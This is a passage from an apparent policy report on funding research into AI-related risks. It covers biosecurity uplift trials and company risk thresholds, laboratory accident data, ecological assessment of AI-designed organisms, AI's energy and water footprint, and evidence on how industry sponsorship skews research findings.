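| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of an effect |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Slightly better, but too few people to tell |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | No significant difference |

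### What companies' risk thresholds require

A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a company promises to add stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework sets two for biology. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give people with basic training meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

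Definitions like these describe a real-world effect but don't include a test that would prove it. A company therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough and which way to err when the evidence is unclear. In a controlled trial Anthropic ran in 2025, people using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and people using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out.

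This is a sensible rule, and it makes laboratory trials less urgent, because a company that adds safeguards whenever it is in doubt doesn't need to wait for a trial result. But safeguards also block legitimate biologists, so a company under commercial pressure may start to want proof of danger before adding them. METR advises companies to build safeguards early and to decide in advance what trial result would trigger them.

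In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection judges its Beam model by a different standard, which is how much risk the model adds to what is already available. In a small trial, novices drew up written plans with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from another developer. The trial involved no laboratory work, so it could not show whether the plans would succeed, and Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Comparing a model with its rivals is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam would achieve little if Kimi K3 were just as helpful. As a general rule, however, this standard allows each new model to be slightly more helpful than the last, so the danger can grow a great deal without any company exceeding its limit.

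OpenAI's tests have moved towards measuring what a model can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests, in which the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, invent new methods for computational biology, and carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. These tests are closer to the "Critical" threshold, because somebody developing a new threat would need scientific judgement, not just instructions. They don't measure how much a person would gain from the model, and a simulated laboratory leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real one. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a similar point about older tests. Those tests use tidy images chosen for scientific papers, whereas daily work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

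### What nobody measures about accidents

Much less is known about accidents, with or without AI. In a 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen between 2000 and 2021. That is about 14 infections a year worldwide, which is almost certainly far below the true number, because the review could count only what somebody had noticed, traced to a laboratory and made public. One type of salmonella accounted for half of the cases, so a few well-investigated outbreaks probably dominate the record.

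To calculate an accident rate, researchers need more than a complete list of accidents. They also need to know how many people work with each organism and how often they carry out each procedure. Without these numbers, a laboratory that reports five spills looks worse than one that reports none, even though it may do more work or report more honestly. Laboratories have little reason to volunteer information about accidents, because they would take the blame for mistakes that mainly help other laboratories learn.

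There is also little evidence on how well precautions work. In 2023, the Biosafety Research Road Map, a project by the World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House, published reviews of what is known about a range of pathogens. The reviews found gaps in basic knowledge, such as how many particles it takes to infect a person and which disinfection methods work. Without this evidence, laboratories rely on custom and caution, so they may be spending heavily on a precaution that adds nothing while missing a cheap one that would help. Experiments could settle many of these questions. For instance, researchers could release a harmless tracer in a laboratory and measure how far it spreads under different routines.

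AI could change the risk of laboratory accidents by bringing in more beginners, handing work to machines, and producing organisms that nobody has handled before. Nobody has measured any of these effects well. AI may make beginners safer by reminding them of precautions, or less safe by giving confident wrong advice. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could provide some of the missing data if it counted spills, contaminated gloves and near misses as carefully as successes.

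Automated laboratories keep people away from the samples, which should prevent many infections, but they can also run far more experiments. Suppose a laboratory does 10,000 experiments a year by hand and has 2 incidents. If robots halve the incident rate but let the laboratory do 100,000 experiments a year, it will have 10 incidents a year. The people most exposed may then be the technicians who clear a jammed machine and can't tell what is inside it.

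*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. AutoDNA simulates each set of machine instructions before carrying it out, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in place, but a dangerous experiment with flawless instructions would pass. One of AutoDNA's creators says that such a laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human approval and a way to pause experiments under way. The demonstrations are poor evidence about how automation would affect work with infectious organisms, because they used only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells, and people still had to prepare materials and deal with some breakdowns.

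Biological design tools, which are AI models that propose new proteins or genes, can make it harder to choose laboratory precautions. A laboratory normally chooses them by looking up the organism or its closest relative, which works less well for a design with no close relative. Researchers have already used such tools to produce 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. All 16 were based on one known virus, so a laboratory could still look up their relative, but their genetic sequences contained a good deal that was new. Chan and colleagues stress that being new does not make an organism harmful, and they know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. It is still unclear what precautions to take before anyone knows whether a new organism is harmful. Researchers could study this safely by predicting the traits of harmless designs and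 checking how often the predictions are wrong. The effects of organisms released on purpose belong to environmental risk assessment.

The number of people using these tools is also growing. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. These tools used to require specialist skill, but according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, general-purpose AI agents can increasingly do parts of the design work. More users means more legitimate research, but also more chances of misuse and more work by people without biosafety training.

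### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024 and $65 million in 2025. In 2026, it had committed more than $150 million by September. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave biosecurity about $2.6 million in 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation could become another large funder. Manifund reports that in July 2026 the foundation named Dan Wattendorf as head of its work on biological resilience. It plans to give $130 million in AI resilience grants across four areas, including biology. An equal split would give biology about $33 million, but the foundation has not announced how it will divide the money. As of November, it had no application process for AI safety work.

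Government budgets are much larger and mostly pay for other things. Britain spends about £1.5 billion a year on its 2023 biological security strategy, spread over disease surveillance, public health and defence. The EU set aside €6 billion for its health emergency authority for 2022 to 2027, largely to develop and stockpile medical supplies. The United States has long spent the most on medical defences, but it has been cutting some of that spending. In August 2025 its health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

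Governments spend little on the overlap between AI and biosecurity. The UK AI Security Institute funds its work on biology and chemistry from a total budget of just under $60 million a year. The American AI centre has at most $10 million for all its work. The EU's €9 million call for technical help with AI risks, described earlier, had six lots, one of which covered chemical and biological risks.

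| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $150M in 2026, by September | Biosecurity grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | Unknown part of $130M | Biological resilience |
| UK biological security strategy | About £1.5B a year, as of 2023 | Surveillance, public health and defence |
| EU health emergency authority | €6B for 2022 to 2027 | Mainly medical supplies |
| Active Site's trial | $1.9M | One laboratory trial with 153 people |

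None of these totals separates out spending on preventing laboratory accidents. Universities and companies pay for safety cabinets, training and inspections, but this spending doesn't fund research into which precautions work. Funders whose programmes are called biosecurity tend to look for projects against deliberate attacks. No large philanthropic funder has a comparable programme for accident research, and AI companies would gain little by paying for it, since a spill in a university laboratory seldom damages the company whose chatbot advised the researchers. This is indirect evidence that accident research is underfunded. A grant-by-grant count would provide stronger evidence.

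The amounts needed are modest. Two trials a year, each as expensive as Active Site's, would cost $3.8 million, about 2.5% of what Coefficient committed to biosecurity in roughly the first eight months of 2026. A pooled system for reporting accidents would mostly need a few staff and a promise of confidentiality.

### The case for public laboratories

Some of this work suits public laboratories better than companies or charities. Public laboratories have secure buildings and trained safety staff, and they can keep a sensitive result secret while still passing it to people who need it. A university team that discovers a dangerous ability in a new model has no good option, because publishing the result could help an attacker, while withholding it would keep it from people who could use it to reduce the risk. A public laboratory can also run a study every year, regardless of when companies release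 models, and it can compel or pay other laboratories to share accident records in a way that a charity cannot.

Funding that is independent of AI developers matters too. Active Site's trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members made the models being tested. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which also authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, which made it hard for anyone to distort the result. Still, the main finding was reassuring for the companies, and readers would trust a similar finding more if it came from somebody with no stake in it.

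Government control also has drawbacks. The UK institute's laboratory studies could be the most informative evidence on current models, but outsiders can't assess them because so little is public. A government might withhold a result that embarrassed it or harmed a national AI company. A workable compromise is to publish the methods, the number of participants and the overall effect, but withhold details that would help someone repeat the dangerous part.

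### Two objections

Critics of this research worry that it creates the hazard it is meant to measure. A trial teaches beginners skills they did not have. An attacker can learn from a published result which model to use, and every extra laboratory that handles dangerous organisms is another place where an accident could happen. Active Site reduced the danger by using a harmless virus, splitting the work into separate tasks and asking outside experts about the risks of publishing. These measures also made the trial less realistic, which is acceptable for novices because the basic skills are the same. A trial in which experts try to design something new is harder to justify, because the result would be dangerous knowledge. Such studies should probably use only simulations and harmless substitutes. Research on accident rates and disinfection hardly raises this problem.

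The other objection is that general defences against pandemics are a better use of the money. Cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and faster vaccines would help against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, even if every estimate of the risk from AI were wrong. A trial protects nobody by itself, so it is worth funding only if somebody acts differently because of the result.

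This is a strong argument about where most of the money should go, but a weaker one against spending a few million dollars a year on measurement, because the results can redirect much larger sums. METR reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict its results. According to Hong and colleagues, the group predicted that 12% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The trial therefore showed, as spending on ventilation could not have, that the specialists whom governments and funders ask for advice were wrong about both how hard the work is for beginners and how much AI would help.

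Accident prevention can also stop an outbreak before it starts, while general defences such as vaccines and clean air only limit the damage afterwards, at a far higher cost per outbreak. A funder convinced by the case for pandemic defences could support both, and would learn more from the next million dollars spent on accident data than from the next million added to a vaccine budget of several hundred million.

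## Environmental risk assessment

In debates about AI, environmental risk assessment can mean two things. Ecologists use the term for estimating the effects of releasing an organism that AI helped to design. Others use it for measuring the energy, water and materials that AI systems consume. Regulators have assessed genetically modified organisms for decades, but their methods may not work for the most unusual new designs. Good methods exist for measuring what AI systems consume, but AI companies keep much of the data secret.

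### The steps of an ecological assessment

Most countries follow similar steps, listed in an annex to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on modified organisms. Suppose a company wants to spray farmland with a soil bacterium that carries an AI-designed enzyme for breaking down an old weedkiller. The assessment might go like this, with invented numbers.

1. The assessors decide what to protect and what counts as harm. They choose earthworms on neighbouring land, and define harm as a fall in numbers of more than 20% that lasts over a year.
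2. They work out how the harm could happen. The bacterium would have to survive, spread next door and produce enough of some breakdown product to poison the worms.
3. They estimate the hazard. In the laboratory, earthworms tolerate up to 10 milligrams of the breakdown product per kilogram of soil.
4. They estimate exposure. Experiments in sealed boxes of soil and a computer model suggest that neighbouring land would contain 2 milligrams per kilogram.
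5. They combine the two into an overall risk. The expected exposure is a fifth of the dose that the worms tolerate, so the risk looks low.
6. They decide how to reduce the remaining risk and what to monitor after the release.

A chemical usually becomes more dilute after its release, but a bacterium can multiply. If the bacteria next door doubled three times and the breakdown product increased in proportion, exposure would rise from 2 milligrams to 16, well above the tolerated dose. Exposure also depends on the weather, the soil and competing species, so it is the hardest part of many assessments of living things.

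American regulators ask four questions about a modified organism, according to *Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research Grants Program* (2026), a call for proposals from NIFA, the research funding agency of the US Department of Agriculture. They ask whether there is a hazard, how likely it is, how severe and widespread the effects would be, and whether the effects go beyond those of an unmodified organism or of one that got a similar trait by other means.

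### When there is no familiar relative

Comparing a modified crop with an unmodified relative makes the assessment manageable. Nobody can test everything about maize, but people have grown and eaten it for thousands of years. If a modified variety matches ordinary maize in everything except one new protein, assessors can concentrate on that protein. With Bt maize, which makes its own insecticide, even the protein was familiar. It comes from a soil bacterium, and organic farmers already used such proteins against insects.

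An AI-designed protein may have no close known relative. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues reported in *Science* that their AI model, ESM3, had designed a fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the nearest known one. Assessors normally search databases for toxins and allergens that resemble a new protein. When a protein is this unusual, finding no match is weak evidence of safety, because the databases contain only proteins that people have already studied.

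Assessment gets harder as more of an organism's genetic material is new. If a maize plant contains one unfamiliar protein, assessors can still compare the rest of the plant with ordinary maize. A microbe with a largely new genome might differ from its nearest relative in how fast it grows, what it feeds on and which other microbes it exchanges genes with. The 16 AI-designed viruses described earlier were all based on one known virus, so they could still be compared with it. Without such a comparison, assessors would have to study the organism in sealed soil or water, and they might not know which effects to look for.

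In 2020, the European Food Safety Authority's panel on genetically modified organisms considered microbes made with synthetic biology, which means designing or rebuilding living things, often with genes made from scratch. The panel concluded that its existing guidance was a useful basis but needed updating. It expected familiar kinds of hazard, but thought the new microbes might interact with their surroundings more effectively, which could increase exposure. The opinion predates the wide use of AI tools for designing proteins, so it doesn't settle how to assess a design with no known relative.

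### The UN biodiversity convention

In 2018 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that new developments in synthetic biology needed broad and regular assessment. That work continued on a smaller scale after their 2024 conference, according to Third World Network, a campaign group that wants stricter control of the technology.

A new expert group met in Montreal for four days in May 2026. It chose five priorities from 12 areas of recent development but had time to discuss only one, AI and computational biology. CBD's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026) lists ten possible harms from AI in this area. AI could help people design plants and microbes that outcompete wild ones. It could also make risk assessment harder, because people may be unable to find out why a model reached a result, and because new designs could appear faster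 than regulators can check or even detect them.

The experts also listed possible benefits, including better computer models for predicting risks. They thought making organisms fitter could be useful in contained settings, such as industrial tanks, but harmful if the organisms escaped. This is a reason to assess each organism together with its intended use. The list is preliminary, and the experts did not estimate how likely or serious any of these effects were.

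They also lacked good evidence. They concluded that the independent study of synthetic biology they had received from the convention's secretariat was not rigorous enough. They criticised its search terms, its exclusion of some papers because of the journals they appeared in, and the low number of survey responses. They asked for enough time and resources to do future studies properly. An online forum earlier in the year had attracted 347 people from 64 countries, but few came from biosafety organisations, according to *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026), an account by EBSA, a European association of biosafety professionals.

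Governments disagreed about what to do next. One version of the draft decision proposed a new expert group to continue work on AI and the other four priorities. In its comments, IIFB (2026), a forum that represents indigenous peoples in the negotiations, added the effects on indigenous peoples and local communities as a sixth priority. The draft sent to the October conference included a statement that there is no clear method for assessing how new developments affect biodiversity, but CBD put it in square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on.

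The conference, held in Yerevan, adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long account of the main outcomes, covers money first and has no separate section on either topic. Rich countries had promised $20 billion a year for nature by 2025 but failed to provide it, and delegates pointed to a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030. International environmental funds pay to train officials and scientists in developing countries, so the cuts could leave those countries with fewer people able to assess a new organism.

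### Traits, design methods and independence

Critics of genetic engineering want more risk research from people with no stake in the products. The German report *… weit jenseits aller Kontrolle und Vorhersage*, by Juhas, Bauer-Panskus and Then (2026), treats the combination of AI and genetic engineering as a risk to biological diversity. Their institute, Testbiotech, campaigns for research independent of the biotechnology industry, and a Greenpeace foundation supported the report. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) argues that countries, especially developing ones, need to be able to assess and regulate synthetic biology before they can make sound decisions about it.

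*CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026), from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, argues that countries need the capacity to develop gene drives and benefit from them, rather than additional assessments. Gene drives are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would allow, and the network promotes research on them. Some of the same investment would serve both development and assessment, since a laboratory that can develop a modified mosquito can usually test one. But the developers shouldn't be the only people who test it, so a country also needs independent experts.

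Another reply to the critics is that an organism's risk depends on its traits, not on how it was designed. A drought-tolerant grass might invade a meadow whether it came from a traditional breeder or an AI model. In BMBF (2014), a review of 25 years of biosafety research funded by Germany's research ministry, the plant scientist Joachim Schiemann asked whether assessments should focus more on a plant's new traits than on how breeders produced them. He quoted a Swiss research programme's finding that special treatment of genetically modified plants was increasingly hard to justify scientifically.

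Harm does come from an organism's traits, but assessors have to discover those traits before they can judge them. The design method can help them decide how closely to look. A breeder who crosses two wheat varieties mostly rearranges genes that people have eaten for centuries, while an AI model can propose a protein that has never existed. It would make sense to base scrutiny on how much an organism differs from familiar ones. A small AI-designed change to a well-known wheat gene would then need only a light check, while a plant with a completely unfamiliar protein would need a full one, even if a person had designed the protein by hand.

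### The American set-aside

US law requires the Department of Agriculture to reserve at least 2% of its spending on biotechnology research for grants to study the technology's risks. Congress set the minimum at 1% in 1990 and raised it to 2% in 2002.

The programme is still running. In 2026, NIFA offered about $5 million and expected to make seven awards, with a limit of $650,000 for each research project. Projects last two to four years, so one funded at the limit receives about $160,000 to $325,000 a year, which might pay for one or two researchers and some fieldwork.

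The grants have not grown for years. In 2017 the programme made 13 awards worth nearly $5.4 million (Lab Manager, *NIFA Biotechnology Grants Put Science at Center of Food Safety Policy*, 2017). In 2024 it supported eight research projects and three conferences with $5.3 million (Bergeson and Hutton, *NIFA Announces $5.3 Million Investment in Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research*, 2024). Prices rose by about a third between 2017 and 2026, so $5 million now buys roughly 30% less research than the 2017 grants did.

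If the $5 million is exactly 2%, the department spends $250 million a year on biotechnology research. A fixed share should protect risk research from shifting political priorities, but the law lets the secretary of agriculture define what counts as biotechnology research, so a narrow definition can shrink the grants without changing the percentage. The set-aside also doesn't draw on the research budgets of private companies or other departments, where much of the work on AI-designed organisms happens.

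The research is meant to help regulators make decisions. Applicants can study how far modified organisms spread, whether their genes move into wild relatives, how to limit gene drives, or how to remove an organism that escapes. The programme prefers exploratory work outside well-studied areas. It covers organisms with genes made from scratch, so a crop with an AI-designed protein would qualify. It also asks applicants to follow the department's general research priorities, the first of which is to make farmers and ranchers more profitable. A study that might keep a profitable product off the market fits that priority badly, though ecological research fits better with others, such as protection from invasive species and healthier soil.

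### Germany's biosafety programme

Between 1987 and 2014, Germany's research ministry spent more than €100 million on over 300 biosafety projects. This averaged roughly €330,000 per project and €4 million a year, a little less than the American programme spends now. More than 140 of the projects assessed the safety of genetically modified plants. Independent experts chose the projects, and over 60 universities and research institutes took part.

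More than 20 projects examined Bt maize. Researchers first fed its pollen, leaves or purified insecticide to animals that live in or near maize fields. The insecticide harmed a few species, particularly butterflies, which are closely related to the moth it is meant to kill. The researchers then grew Bt maize alongside ordinary varieties for several years and counted the insects. They found no harm to those species in the fields, because the doses were far lower than in the laboratory.

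Spraying ordinary maize with a chemical insecticide clearly reduced the number and variety of insects. The weather and the choice of conventional variety also had larger effects than the Bt trait. The researchers would have overstated the danger if they had stopped after the laboratory work, but they needed that work to know which animals to watch most closely in the fields.

Germany's research ministry (BMBF) concludes that the modified crops it studied posed no greater risk to the environment than conventionally bred ones. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about genetic engineering in general, after 130 projects that cost €300 million over 25 years. This is strong evidence about crops with a few genes from known organisms, but much weaker evidence about AI-designed proteins. It also doesn't cover animals well, since the German government told parliament that the ministry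 funded no projects on modified livestock.

Critics also questioned how the ministry chose what to fund. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, says the ministry refused without giving reasons to continue funding three projects that had found signs of ecological harm. In *BMBF mit sich zufrieden*, Potthof accuses the ministry of using its anniversary review to celebrate itself instead of answering its critics. Funders turn down many good projects, so the refusals don't prove that the ministry was hiding bad news, but outsiders could have judged that if it had published its reasons.

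Publication can also distort the record in the other direction. Schiemann writes that researchers who found no harm sometimes struggled to publish their results in leading journals. People who read only those journals could therefore think modified crops are more dangerous than the full set of studies suggests.

In 2014 the ministry said that its future programmes would study the effects of new plant varieties regardless of how they were bred. This followed from its results, but it left Germany without a programme devoted to modified organisms when AI models began to design proteins a few years later.

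### What research on AI-designed organisms lacks

Some of the missing data are about how nature behaves normally. Researchers can't tell whether a new microbe has disturbed a soil if they don't know how much the soil changes in a normal year. For the same reason, the American programme accepts studies of how unmodified species mate, move and behave. Funders can solve this problem fairly directly by paying for surveys and long-term field sites.

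Money can't solve the lack of a method as directly. There is no agreed way to assess an organism with no familiar relative, or to search for effects its designers did not intend. The prediction tests on harmless designs, suggested earlier for laboratory precautions, could help here if researchers ran them in sealed soil or water and checked whether the errors grow as the designs become less familiar. One American grant could fund a project of this kind, but covering different kinds of organism would take many such projects.

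No source measures the funding shortfall for this research. The German programme gives a rough idea of what a thorough answer costs. At its average cost per project, 20 projects on Bt maize would cost about €7 million. At that rate, studying 50 unfamiliar organisms would cost €350 million, more than three times the programme's whole budget. Methods that work for many organisms are therefore especially valuable. If a quick test could show that 40 of the 50 needed only a light check, it would save €280 million, minus the cost of developing the test and doing the light checks.

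A funder does not have to pay for all of this before someone proposes to release such an organism. But the German field trials took several years, so a regulator who receives an application with no earlier research may have to choose between a long delay and a decision based on guesswork.

### What a full account of AI's footprint includes

The UN expert group's list of possible harms from AI also included the resources its computing uses and the environmental damage it causes. Researchers measure these effects with life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects from mining its raw materials to disposing of it. For an AI model, that includes making the chips and servers, building the data centre, training the model, answering users' requests, and dealing with worn-out hardware.

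This invented example covers only the emissions from running an AI service. Its servers use 1 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Cooling and other losses add 20%, so the data centre needs 1.2 million. If the local grid emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the service causes 480 tonnes of emissions. On a grid that runs mainly on nuclear or hydroelectric power and emits 0.03 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it would cause 36 tonnes.

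Suppose the data centre evaporates 1 million litres of water to cool its servers, and the power stations that supply it evaporate another 3.6 million, at 3 litres per kilowatt-hour. A company that reported only its own cooling water would leave out more than three-quarters of the water the service consumes. Evaporating a million litres also matters much more in a dry region in August than in a wet one in January.

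Measuring only electricity use leaves out the environmental harm from hardware. If making a server causes 2 tonnes of emissions, that is half a tonne per year of use if the server lasts four years, but a whole tonne per year if a better chip makes it obsolete after two. A full assessment should also cover the metals in the equipment, the water and chemicals used in chip factories, and what happens to old machines.

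### What companies withhold and what researchers estimate

To do these calculations for a particular model, researchers need to know which chips the developer used, for how long and where. They also need to know how many requests the model answers, how much capacity stands idle, and how much computing went into failed training runs. AI companies rarely publish this information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much energy they use, but the record is for regulators. Chip manufacturers know the most about materials and factory emissions, and they too treat many details as trade secrets.

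A few companies have published figures on the electricity and water their AI models use. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) estimated that the median text request to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. About 42% of the electricity went to things other than the active AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory, idle machines and cooling. A separate, narrower calculation gave 0.10 watt-hours. In the same year, a life-cycle assessment by the French developer Mistral estimated the water use for one page of text from its Large 2 model at 45 millilitres.

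Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, but the two aren't comparable. Google counted only the water used at its data centres, while Mistral also counted water used in the wider supply chain. The models and the length of the answers differed too. Google's figure leaves out training, and because it is for the median request, it doesn't reflect the small number of very demanding requests that may use much of the energy. Until companies agree on what to count, people can't use such figures to choose the cleaner service.

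Figures for energy use per request become outdated quickly. An AI agent can call a model thousands of times during one task. At 0.24 watt-hours per call, 5,000 calls would use 1.2 kilowatt-hours, and each call may need far more computing than a short chat did in 2025.

Estimates for the whole industry avoid some of these problems because researchers can work from sales of servers and national electricity data.

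| Study | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, *Energy and AI* (2025) | Electricity for all data centres worldwide | 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of world use, and about 945 in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2024) | Electricity for all US data centres | 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and 325 to 580 in 2028 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2024) | Water for all US data centres | 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and about 800 billion at power stations |
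| *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) | Discarded hardware from generative AI worldwide | 1.2 to 5 million tonnes in total from 2020 to 2030 |

The electricity and water figures include data centres that store email or stream video, so they are upper limits for AI in the years measured. The forecasts are much less certain. The top of the American range for 2028 is almost 80% above the bottom, largely because nobody knows how many AI chips companies will install or how intensively they will run them. The highest estimate for discarded hardware is about four times the lowest. These studies show that AI's use of electricity is growing fast, but they are too coarse to predict whether a new data centre will lower a town's water table.

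### Who pays for research on AI's footprint

Governments pay for most of the industry-wide estimates. The US Department of Energy funded the Berkeley study, which Congress requested, and member governments finance the International Energy Agency. The US National Science Foundation is giving $12 million over five years to Carbon Connect, a university project on reducing the carbon footprint of computing. Companies pay for studies of their own models, sometimes with outside help. Mistral, for example, worked with a consultancy and the French government's environmental agency.

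The philanthropic AI safety funders described earlier concentrate on misalignment, misuse and security, so they are not obvious candidates to fund environmental risk assessment. No source measures the funding gap in this area either, and the amount spent worldwide is unknown.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to research on electricity and water use. A university team with an extra $5 million would still have to guess how many requests a model answers. Research on materials and local ecosystems needs money as well as data, because researchers must trace metals through the supply chain or spend several years measuring streams and wells near data centres. Methods are a smaller problem, though researchers still disagree about how to divide the environmental impact of training among a model's users, and whether a company that buys renewable energy certificates should count its electricity as clean.

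Disclosure rules could at first achieve more than research grants. The EU already requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use, but the public gets only combined figures. If governments published the figures for each site, hydrologists could compare a data centre's water use with the local supply. Operators already measure most of these quantities to pay their bills.

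## The case for public funding of independent research

AI companies and philanthropists have little reason to pay for studies of laboratory accidents or of a data centre's effect on local wells. Governments could pay for such work, and the argument that they should rests on four premises:

- Risk research is a public good, so private buyers supply too little of it.
- AI companies have a stake in the findings, which can bias the research they fund.
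- A few donors supply most of the philanthropic money.
- Some research needs legal powers or a public legitimacy that only governments can provide.

All four are at least partly true, but they support different policies.

### What the premises support

The public good premise is a reason for someone other than the companies to pay, but not for one national government to pay alone. Suppose a £1 million project would prevent £20 million of harm worldwide, and a country with 4% of the world's people gets 4% of the benefit. The country gains £800,000, less than the project costs, so its government has the same reason as a company to wait for others to pay. If ten such countries split the bill, each pays £100,000 and still gains £800,000. This favours international funds such as the Alignment Project, and spending public money on research that companies can't profit from, since they will often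 pay for the rest themselves.

Philanthropic funding is concentrated, which is a reason to want more large funders of any kind. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of what philanthropists expect to give in 2026, so a topic its staff rate poorly may find no other large funder. A new billionaire donor would help with this as much as a government would, but that donor's wealth might well consist of AI shares, while tax revenue comes from the whole economy.

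Only the premise about legal powers points to governments alone. Developers decide who can study their models, and researchers who probe those models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). A government can require access and protect researchers from lawsuits, but this depends more on legislation than on funding. Such a law could open a company's records even to researchers paid by a charity, and without it a public grant may not get researchers any access.

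Legitimacy matters when research leads to restrictions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. People may accept a ban more readily if the evidence comes from a body that answers to voters than if it comes from a laboratory funded by a rich donor.

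Whether a company's stake really changes what researchers find is a question for evidence, and most of it comes from other industries.

### Sponsored research in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on how findings vary with funding, because thousands of clinical trials ask similar questions and most declare who paid. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

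The evidence on side effects is much weaker. Only four papers compared them, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93. This comparison is the closest to risk research, which also looks for harm.

Cochrane found that the sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who checked only the methods would miss the problem. A company can get a favourable result without breaking any rule, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

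Sponsorship can also affect how researchers describe their results. In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the data less often. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal research on a type of heart drug. The studies without company money measured larger benefits, yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of the 19 sponsored studies, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

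The degree of company involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because doctors tend to cite successes.

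### Conflicts of interest in research on modified crops

Companies control access to the product in research on genetically modified crops, as they do in AI research. Seed licences let a company forbid research on a crop even after putting it on sale, according to Diels, Cunha and colleagues in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (2011).

The larger of two studies on this research is about Bt crops, which make their own insecticide. In *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016) sorted 672 articles by result and by whether they covered efficacy (how well the crops control pests) or durability (how long this lasts before the pests become resistant). Of the 579 articles whose industry ties they could determine, two in five had an author who worked for a company that sells such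 crops or had funding from one.

| | Articles with company ties | Articles without |
|---|---|---|
| Share that studied efficacy | 51% | 30% |
| Efficacy results that favoured the companies | 69% | 54% |
| Durability results that favoured the companies | 38% | 28% |
| All results that favoured the companies | 54% | 36% |

These figures can distinguish biased results from a biased choice of questions. Efficacy studies tend to favour the companies regardless of who does them, and researchers with company ties did more of them. If those researchers had divided their work between the two topics as other researchers did, 47% of their results would have been favourable instead of 54%. The choice of topic therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 18-point gap. The other 11 points come from different results on the same topic.

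Those 11 points don't prove that anyone distorted a result. Researchers with company ties may have tested better crops or used different methods. The results could also affect which ties are recorded. A company might ask to be left out of the acknowledgements of a disappointing study, or researchers might invite a company scientist to become a co-author once the results look good.

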